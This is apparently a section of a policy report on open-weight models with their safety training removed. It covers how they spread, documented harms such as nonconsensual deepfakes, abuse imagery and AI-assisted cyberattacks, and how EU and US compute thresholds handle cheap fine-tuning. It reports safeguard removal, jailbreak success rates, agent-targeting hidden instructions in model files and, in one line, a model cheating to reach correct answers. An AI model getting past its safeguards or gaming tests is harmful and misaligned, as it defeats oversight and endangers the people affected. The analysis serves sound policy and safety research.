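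KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) documents one case in which a file survived a takedown. Hugging Face had disabled five repositories whose model files contained malicious software or hidden instructions for AI agents, and several of them were advertised as uncensored. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the files still available from Ollama, under the same username and with an identical digital fingerprint. The page showed 173 downloads. The uploader had apparently posted the file in both places, so it stayed available without anyone else copying it.

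Because a few large accounts supply so many of the copies, 10a Labs suggests that changes at those accounts would affect availability more than action against producers would. That is plausible in the short run, but it is uncertain whether the effect would last. Conversion software is public, and Hugging Face offers its own conversion service, so other people could take over the work. No study has measured how quickly this happens after a large copier disappears.

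### What developers build with them

Application code gives some indication of what people want from these models. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use a safety-removed model or recommend one to their users. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and 16% were document-processing programs.

About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the automated removal tool existed. 10a Labs instead links the increase to the growth of Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their documentation. Thirty percent of the applications use a single family of models with their safety training removed, mainly because Ollama's library includes it by default. Application builders seem to value easy installation more than a wide choice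 of models.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that takes advantage of missing safeguards, which could include a lot of sexual or violent fiction. As with the models, no human checked a sample of these classifications.

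Lin and colleagues found a much lower share of malicious applications in a manual review. Two security professionals spent seven days examining 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used models without safeguards. They judged 14 of these (6%) to be malicious, 11 for role-play and 3 for storytelling, and considered most of the others benign. The two studies covered different periods and used different criteria for what counted as malicious, so the share may not have risen from 6% to 25%.

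Many of the applications may also have few users. The 1,643 in 10a Labs' study had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each. Stars are like bookmarks, and people can run a program without starring it. A malicious description shows what the developer wanted to advertise, but not whether the program works or anyone has used it against a victim.

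## What harm has been traced to derivative models?

The clearest harm from derivative models so far is sexual imagery of real people who never agreed to it. The evidence on cyberattacks is weaker, and there is very little on biological weapons.

To document harm from a derivative model, somebody has to find an abusive image or a real attack and connect it to the model. A download page shows only that the model is available. A test can show what it can do, such as write a working attack on a web browser, but doesn't identify a victim.

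Even then, the modification may have made little difference. The subscriber who used Heron-Noir to threaten a neighbour could have written the threats without help, or gotten them from a closed model by disguising the request. A derivative adds harm only when people use it to do harmful things they couldn't have done, or wouldn't have bothered to do, without it.

### Adapters made to depict real people

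By the end of 2024, uploaders to Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, and at least 80% were LoRA adapters. Most were named after a particular person, and a user who loads one with a base model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux can make new pictures of that person.

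These adapters take little effort to make. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and one online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, and one had uploaded 975.

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face to find out who the models depict. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. No model page they examined mentioned the subject's consent. Some subjects were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

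*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a separate study with a similar total. The study flagged 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai models and other files (15%) as targeting real individuals.

These figures measure availability. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and could not count the images other people made. They also had to infer the purpose of most models. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise sexual uses.

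Civitai later banned models of real people, but users had already copied many of them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes one collection of these copies. Most of the models in it depict female celebrities, and 404 Media has shown that people use such models to make sexual content without the subjects' consent.

### Abusive images in circulation

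*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a photograph of someone and ask others to turn it into sexual imagery. Automated classifiers identified 15,902 abusive images. The researchers added 8,203 videos after checking a sample of 200 and finding that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

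On the 4chan board, 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference arises because an important earlier study covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, while users of the board can ask for images of anyone, including friends and acquaintances.

Linking this documented harm to derivative models requires further evidence. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model family had produced each video and each fully synthetic image. It attributed 42.4% of these images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. The detector could not detect whether someone had modified the model first.

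Other findings suggest that many people had used fine-tuned models to make the images. The board's users shared links, directly or through guides, to 4,216 such models. The publishers of 1,451 of these described them as sexually explicit, and 864 of the explicit ones were adapters for a specific person. SDXL, the version of Stable Diffusion with the most shared adapters, produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the other images, as one would expect if people were using celebrity adapters.

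The modification probably mattered for celebrity images. Earlier research cited by Cui and colleagues found that the original Stable Diffusion models readily produce sexual images but are worse at depicting a particular named person. An adapter supplies that person's likeness. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, so a sexually explicit version has to learn something the original was not taught. In both cases, the modifier adds an ability, which is a larger change than removing a refusal.

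The link to derivative models is less clear when the victim is a private individual. Current tools can produce a sexual image or video from a single photograph, so the person making it no longer needs an adapter trained on the victim. They may still use a model fine-tuned on sexual content in general, but they can also use tools that require no download.

### Closed and ready-made alternatives

Many people use image tools on Hugging Face through Spaces, demonstrations that run in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to show the subject topless. Seven of the nine complied. This shows that safeguards were missing, but the test did not separate derivatives from original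 models, so it does not show whether the safeguards had ever existed or who had removed them.

Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up their own image-editing Spaces, with nothing to suggest a sexual purpose. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked for the person in the uploaded picture to be undressed or otherwise sexualised, and 95% of those people were women. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable.

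These are attempts at abuse, recorded a few months before an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. The number of people behind them is unknown because the researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses. One user could have made many of the attempts by rewording a failed request. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

Closed models have produced sexual images on a much larger scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, compared with fewer than 600 items a day on the 4chan board. The comparison is rough because "sexualised" includes milder images and the board is only one of many places where people share such material. But the Grok case shows that a closed model can cause this harm when its operator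 allows it.

Ready-made "nudify" services are another alternative, some charging as little as $0.06 an image. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 advertisements on Meta's platforms for 13 websites and 6 apps, although some seemed to be scams that never delivered the pictures. These services may themselves run derivative models, in which case the modification matters even though the customer never sees it.

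Someone who wants to turn a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude has several ways to do it, and some would remain even if every derivative model were removed from public view. Derivatives probably add more harm when the user wants many images of one celebrity or wants no company to see the requests.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

Modified models are also used to make child sexual abuse imagery. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from AISI, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) say that LoRA has made it cheap and easy to adapt image models for this purpose. They cite research showing that offenders trade these adapters, and that fine-tuning can restore abilities a base developer tried to exclude by filtering the training data. But they also cite evidence that some unmodified base models can produce such material unintentionally.

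Most available figures describe attempts or availability. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month. In the AI Forensics experiment, 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found adapters on Hugging Face that depict teenage celebrities, most of which seemed to come from an archive of Civitai's models. Closed models have contributed to this harm too, as the Grok estimate includes 23,000 sexualised images of children.

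Researchers can't easily test a suspect adapter by running it, because producing the images may itself be a crime. Africa and colleagues worked only with harmless adapters for this reason. Police forces and specialist hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation can lawfully examine illegal images, so they are better placed to link those images to particular models.

### What open models can do in a cyberattack

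The evidence on hacking comes mostly from tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner never intended, such as letting an intruder in.

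GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written news summary in French from Le Fil IA, reports that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40.

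In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and benefits from this contrast, but other testers have also found GLM-5.3 highly capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI security company Irregular had the model carry out successful multistage attacks.

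Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu had tried to prevent misuse by adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and by training the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the weights.

Versions of GLM-5.3 with their safeguards removed were circulating online by the end of September. They may save an attacker some failed attempts, which could matter in a long automated operation. But an attacker who can usually get past the original's safeguards has little need of a modified version, and the hacking skill comes from Zhipu's training in either case. Other open models' safeguards are similarly easy to get past. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software but complied when testers tried again.

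A closed model might also have worked, though usually with more obstacles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the hacking ability of GLM-5.3's predecessor, released in June, as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. The open model mainly added cheap access without a company monitoring its use.

### Attacks on real targets

Attackers are using open models, although it is seldom clear which ones. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with software designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents carry out the steps of an attack.

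That phrase covers original open models, modified ones and closed models that attackers reach through resold accounts. The NCSC report is therefore evidence of harm involving open models, but not of how much derivatives contributed. The agency added that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

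*AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, points the same way. It draws on data from more than 625,000 customer organisations and found AI speeding up familiar operations, but only limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. Earlier in November, the NCSC had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts at that point had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that AI was helping to uncover. Both NCSC statements could be true if attackers were using AI mostly for work they had previously done in other ways.

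As of 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco credits this observation to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time and such attacks are hard to attribute.

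Because Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, it was able to describe a Chinese-backed group whose AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of each operation. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* recounts the case. Zhipu cannot monitor a copy of GLM-5.3 on an attacker's computer. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Reports from AI companies will therefore tend to overstate the share of attacks that use closed models.

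Investigators would normally have to recover the model file or its settings from a machine the attacker controlled to show that the attacker used a model with its safeguards removed. It is easier to find evidence that such models are available. Underground markets sell jailbroken and custom models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), and Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed a model its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Neither fact shows that a buyer or downloader broke into a system.

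People who download these models can also be harmed. The uploaders of some of the malicious files that KIberblick described lured people by promising an uncensored model.

### Biological weapons

CAISI found that the unmodified GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. This result is about Zhipu's own safeguards, and it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

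To measure the effect of a modification, researchers would have to compare people using a model with its safeguards removed, people using the original model, and people using only a search engine. If the first group did no better than the others on realistic laboratory tasks, the modification would have added little, however many forbidden questions the modified model answered.

Closed models have also raised concern. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites a September disclosure that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. The Decoder mentions a study of terrorist groups that got around the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks. None of this evidence connects a derivative model to an actual or attempted biological attack.

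### Defensive and research uses

Defenders can use the same skills to fix flaws that attackers use to find them. Zhipu argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools without depending on a few companies for access. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists code review, security investigations and deciding which flaws to fix first as possible uses. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

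The largest measured benefit so far comes from a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, which organisations with access used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An open model of similar ability could plausibly do the same for teams that Anthropic did not select, but that possibility is weak evidence of benefit, just as download counts are weak evidence of harm.

Research on abusive imagery offers more concrete examples, including some derivatives. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector that tended to classify photographs as real when AI had altered only the clothing. To find these photographs, they fine-tuned an existing image model on 206 pictures, and it identified 2,363 abusive images that the detector had missed, about 15% of their total. Bouchaud and Semenzin used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to sort the requests they had collected, so that their staff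 had fewer to read.

Closed models could have done some of this work, and Cui and colleagues did use Google's Gemini to tell celebrities from other people. But some research is impossible without the weights. Africa and colleagues made 957 harmless adapters for one version of Stable Diffusion to study whether an adapter's weights reveal what it was trained to depict. They could then look for signs of an adapter's purpose in its weights without generating any images.

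## Why do compute thresholds miss cheap modifications?

Marta's fine-tuning of Heron cost about $4 in computing time. The main laws on advanced AI in the EU and several US states begin to apply at thousands or millions of times as much compute. Lawmakers set these thresholds to identify companies that train powerful models from scratch. Compute works fairly well for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

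### Why lawmakers count compute

A law on powerful AI models needs a way to tell which models it covers. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how it will apply the AI Act, the European Commission uses training compute because it considers a precise list of capabilities unfeasible. It accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

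Compute has practical advantages as a measure. It is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so one number covers both. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips for a large run. This means a regulator can learn about a model before its release. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Test results, by contrast, are available only after training and depend on which tests are used.

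A threshold also keeps the number of regulated models manageable. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold and another 126 that might be. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg add an economic argument for regulating the original developer, who can usually build in safeguards most cheaply and save a thousand businesses from repeating the work.

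### The EU's two thresholds

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. That threshold is about the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

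The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced.

Heron's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 63 times the lower threshold and about two-thirds of the upper one. Alder therefore has the basic duties but not the ones for systemic risk.

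The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had used this power on an open-weight model. But an open-weight model that crosses the threshold is in the systemic-risk category without a designation.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. They became enforceable a year later, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those with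 systemic-risk models. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules do not yet fully apply to many older base models.

The European Commission probably did not revise its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models in 2026, and the one-third rule for modifiers still stands. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* dates them to 18 July 2025, as does the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which lists no later version.

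### The one-third rule

Under the one-third rule, a modifier normally becomes a provider by using more than a third as much compute as the base model's original training. A third of Heron's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.1 × 10²⁴. To find out how much text Marta would need, divide by the six operations that training takes for each parameter and token:

(2.1 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10¹² tokens

That is 5 trillion tokens, a million times the 5 million she used. At the rental price she paid, the computing would cost $4.3 million, compared with her bill of $4.30.

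The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model. If Marta fine-tuned a model ten times the size of Heron on her forty novels, the training would take ten times as many operations, although she would be making much the same change. A fixed threshold would therefore favour people who modify small models.

When modifiers can't find out or estimate how much compute the base model took, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base model poses systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes a stricter earlier draft, with a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifications. Hacker and Holweg describe a draft that already used a third of the base model's compute. Marta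 would have been far below the threshold by either account.

| Training on Heron | FLOP | Tokens | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's fine-tune | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5 million | $4.30 |
| Fixed threshold described by Wilson Sonsini | 3 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | $6,100 |
| Fallback if Heron's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion | $68,000 |
| One-third rule | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | $4.3 million |

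The fallback can produce odd results because the same modification can fall above or below the threshold depending on what the original developer has published. Suppose a medical software company trains Heron on 100 billion tokens of clinical text, which takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. This is far below the one-third threshold if Alder has published enough information to estimate Heron's original compute. Without that information, the fallback threshold applies, and the company exceeds it and may become a provider.

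Merges need almost no compute. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models takes about three operations per weight, or 2.1 × 10¹¹ in total, which is ten million times fewer than Marta's fine-tune. The Commission says the training behind merged weights counts towards the combined model's total, which matters when deciding whether that model poses systemic risk, but the person who merges two versions of Heron has done hardly any training.

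Compute isn't a sensible way to measure compression. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's in-house research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) list compute as a possible measure for fine-tuning but not for quantization. They suggest measuring quantization by how much it reduces the precision of the weights.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a base model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the second company has used only a sixth of the original compute, which is below the rule's one-third cutoff. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft would have made a modifier responsible when the combined total first crossed 10²⁵. They supported this condition because it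 would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing the training between them. The final rule doesn't include it.

A modifier's duties depend on who makes the change as well as on its size. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. If Alder made Heron-Noir itself, it would have to keep Heron's documentation up to date and, if Heron were a systemic-risk model, keep assessing its risks. Neither duty passes to Marta when she makes the same change.

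### What a modifier above the threshold would owe

Even if Marta spent $4.3 million, she would not have to check whether Heron-Noir still refused harmful requests. Under the guidelines, a modifier's duties cover only the modification. She would have to document her changes, describe her new training data and apply a copyright policy to it. Among modifiers, only those who cross the threshold with a systemic-risk base model must evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

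Releasing the model as open source would remove most of the remaining paperwork. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for businesses that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The Commission reasons that an open release already makes much about a model public, though not necessarily its training data.

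To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. A licence that forbids commercial use or requires permission above a certain number of users doesn't qualify, although proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. Charging for optional support is allowed, but showing advertisements on the only site that offers the model counts as making money from it. These conditions concern openness, so a model with its safety training removed can meet all of them.

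Marta might also fall outside the rules because she isn't running a business. The Act covers models that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity". Payment isn't necessary, and the European Commission's FAQ confirms that an open-source release can count. A company that gives away a model to attract customers would probably be covered, but a novelist who shares one as a hobby might not be. The same could be true of many of the accounts that have published a single model with its safeguards removed.

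Jonas and the host have no duties under this part of the Act either. The rules for general-purpose models cover only providers, whereas the rules for AI systems, such as apps and chatbots, also cover importers, distributors and professional users. In an example in the guidelines, a developer uploads a model to somebody else's repository, and the developer is the provider. Jonas didn't develop Heron-Noir, and compressing it is unlikely to change it enough to make him the provider of a new model.

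Hacker and Holweg suggest that a firm could also become a provider by putting its own name on another company's general-purpose model. The Act doesn't say this about models, but they argue by analogy with its rule for high-risk AI systems, under which a business that does this takes over the provider's duties. On their view, a firm that offered Heron under its own brand would be responsible for it without having trained anything. They also think it could avoid this responsibility by using an invented product name unconnected with the firm.

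### Whether removing safeguards is a "significant change"

The one-third rule is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether a modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS calls this the core test and describes the compute figure as a rule of thumb. The European Commission is less flexible in its public summary, which says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a regulator could argue that a modification that uses less compute than that still meets the test.

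Removing refusals wouldn't normally change a model's generality, since the model can still do the same range of tasks. It probably wouldn't count as a significant change in capabilities either. Cao and colleagues' probes suggested that a model has often learned the relevant information even when it refuses a request. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. They point out that a model's propensities can change, and the risk with them, while its capabilities stay the same.

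The remaining argument is about systemic risk, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This argument is hard to make for Heron-Noir, whose base model isn't in that category, but much stronger for a modified version of a systemic-risk model. If the original refused to help with a cyberattack and the modified version gives competent help, the danger to public security has increased.

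One objection is that removing a model's safeguards creates no new risk, because the Commission treats systemic risk as present with or without them. A provider therefore can't get its model out of the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards. But the Commission uses this reasoning to decide whether a model belongs in the category. The test for modifiers is whether the risk has changed, and a model's risk can change a lot while the model stays in the category.

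The second, stronger objection is that, by the Commission's own reasoning, base developers should include the removal of refusals in their risk assessments. The Commission justifies giving duties to modifiers partly by saying that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a large modification will alter the risk. But any developer can foresee that people will remove refusals, because modifiers have been doing so cheaply and in public for years.

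Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from 4chan. If the Act covers only original providers, the organisation has no duty to assess the modified model, and neither does the original provider, because it didn't do the fine-tuning. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply either, since a general chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg conclude that courts should treat some fine-tuners as providers, but a fixed one-third compute threshold would still exclude this organisation unless it used an enormous amount of data.

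Success in court would also create a practical problem. The modifier would take on all the duties for a systemic-risk model, including risk assessments, incident reports and cybersecurity. A large company could manage these duties, but one person with a rented GPU could not. Protecting the weights from theft also makes little sense when anyone can download them.

### How US state laws count fine-tuning

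California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with derivatives more directly. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it as the developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

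Below that threshold, the original developer was still responsible for the derivative. It had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and derivatives from causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This closed the gap that the EU rule leaves, but it also made developers responsible for changes by people they had never met. Many supporters of open models opposed the bill for this reason.

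Marta's fine-tune used 14 million times less compute than SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. The dollar condition would have added little at today's prices, since 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $61 million on rented H100s. It would matter only if the hourly price of an H100 fell below about 48 cents.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of the main threshold. Heron was trained with about a sixteenth of the compute needed to meet it, so SB 1047 would not have applied to Alder or to any version of Heron.

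California's next law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the compute for the original training run together with the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by labeling the last part of its training "fine-tuning".

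SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold when training a model. Someone who spends a few dollars fine-tuning another company's model doesn't meet that definition, even if the model is already over the threshold. The law also has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care over derivatives. It relies mainly on published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, with the fullest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

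New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a cost of more than $5 million. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers, which can transfer abilities for much less than the original training cost. The $5 million minimum would still have excluded ordinary fine-tuners. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, with its main duties falling on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

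Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and is also aimed at large frontier developers. It will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask how a base developer had prepared for people to modify its models, but the audit requirement places no duty on someone like Marta.

### The case for a high threshold

The European Commission deliberately excludes modifiers like Marta. It says its high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present, and describes the rule mainly as preparation for a time when modifiers use more compute.

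A good argument against making every modifier a provider is that models with their safeguards removed are only a tiny fraction of those on Hugging Face. Somebody who teaches a model Welsh or trains it to summarise medical notes would have to prepare the same documents as somebody who removes its refusals. Most of that work would protect nobody, and the AI Office would have to find the few dangerous models among an enormous number of harmless ones.

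The Commission expects a modification above the compute threshold to change a model significantly, and that seems likely. But a modification below the threshold can also cause a significant change, which weakens the argument for using compute to decide which modifications matter. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of a model's safety training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why one compute threshold can't work equally well for every kind of change. Adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on the modifier's goal. The method also matters, because LoRA can produce a similar change with less compute than full fine-tuning. They recommend experiments on the most common methods before regulators rely on compute, cost or the amount of data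 to predict changes in behaviour.

### Triggers based on capability

The European Commission (2025) has published six outside studies on how to classify models, including work on capability tests, safety tests and reach. One option is to compare a model's abilities before and after modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose scoring both versions in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences:

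d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|

Here C₁ to C₄ are the original model's scores, and C₁′ to C₄′ are the modified model's. If the total exceeded a limit set by policymakers, the modified version would count as a new model. The measure works well for a chain of derivatives, because several small improvements in the same direction add up to a large difference.

But it would miss most models that have had their safeguards removed. Suppose Heron scores 6, 5, 5 and 4, and a version modified to remove refusals gets the same scores. The distance between them is zero, even if the original refuses nearly every harmful request and the modified version answers most of them. Training Heron to be much better at mathematics, which may be harmless, would produce a larger distance.

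Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing answers to individual questions. Their suggested measure, CAPA, adjusts for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 90% of the time and chance would produce 60%, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The score depends heavily on the questions. A model with its safeguards removed might answer general-knowledge questions almost identically to its base model, while a suitable set of harmful requests could reveal the difference. The researchers prefer the broader capability scores for deciding when a model is new, but suggest that a later version could include propensities.

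A fixed standard of capability has a different weakness. A law covering every model with dangerous abilities would cover nearly every derivative of a capable base model, including the Welsh tutor. The standard might also move, since the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise. Hacker and Holweg argue for a fairly stable level because an older model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. This matters especially for open-weight models, since people can keep modifying and sharing an old one for years.

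### Triggers based on risk or reach

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. If the review found a major risk, the modifier would become a provider no matter how little compute the change used. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The review could also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to documents from a nuclear regulator.

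A review of the data and the purpose would deal well with deliberate removal of safeguards, because the modifier's aim makes the risk obvious, but it would work less well when safeguards are weakened by accident. Marta would see nothing alarming in forty novels, and the people who compiled Alpaca saw nothing alarming in everyday instructions. Yet harmless data weakened refusals in most of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, and the review would probably have passed them.

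Testing the finished model would catch more of these modifications. A rule could apply when compliance with a standard set of harmful requests rose by more than a certain amount. The test would take little compute. Generating 330 answers of 500 tokens each with Heron takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 1% of what Marta used for training, although generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Each version would need its own test, because results can differ widely even between repeats of the same training run.

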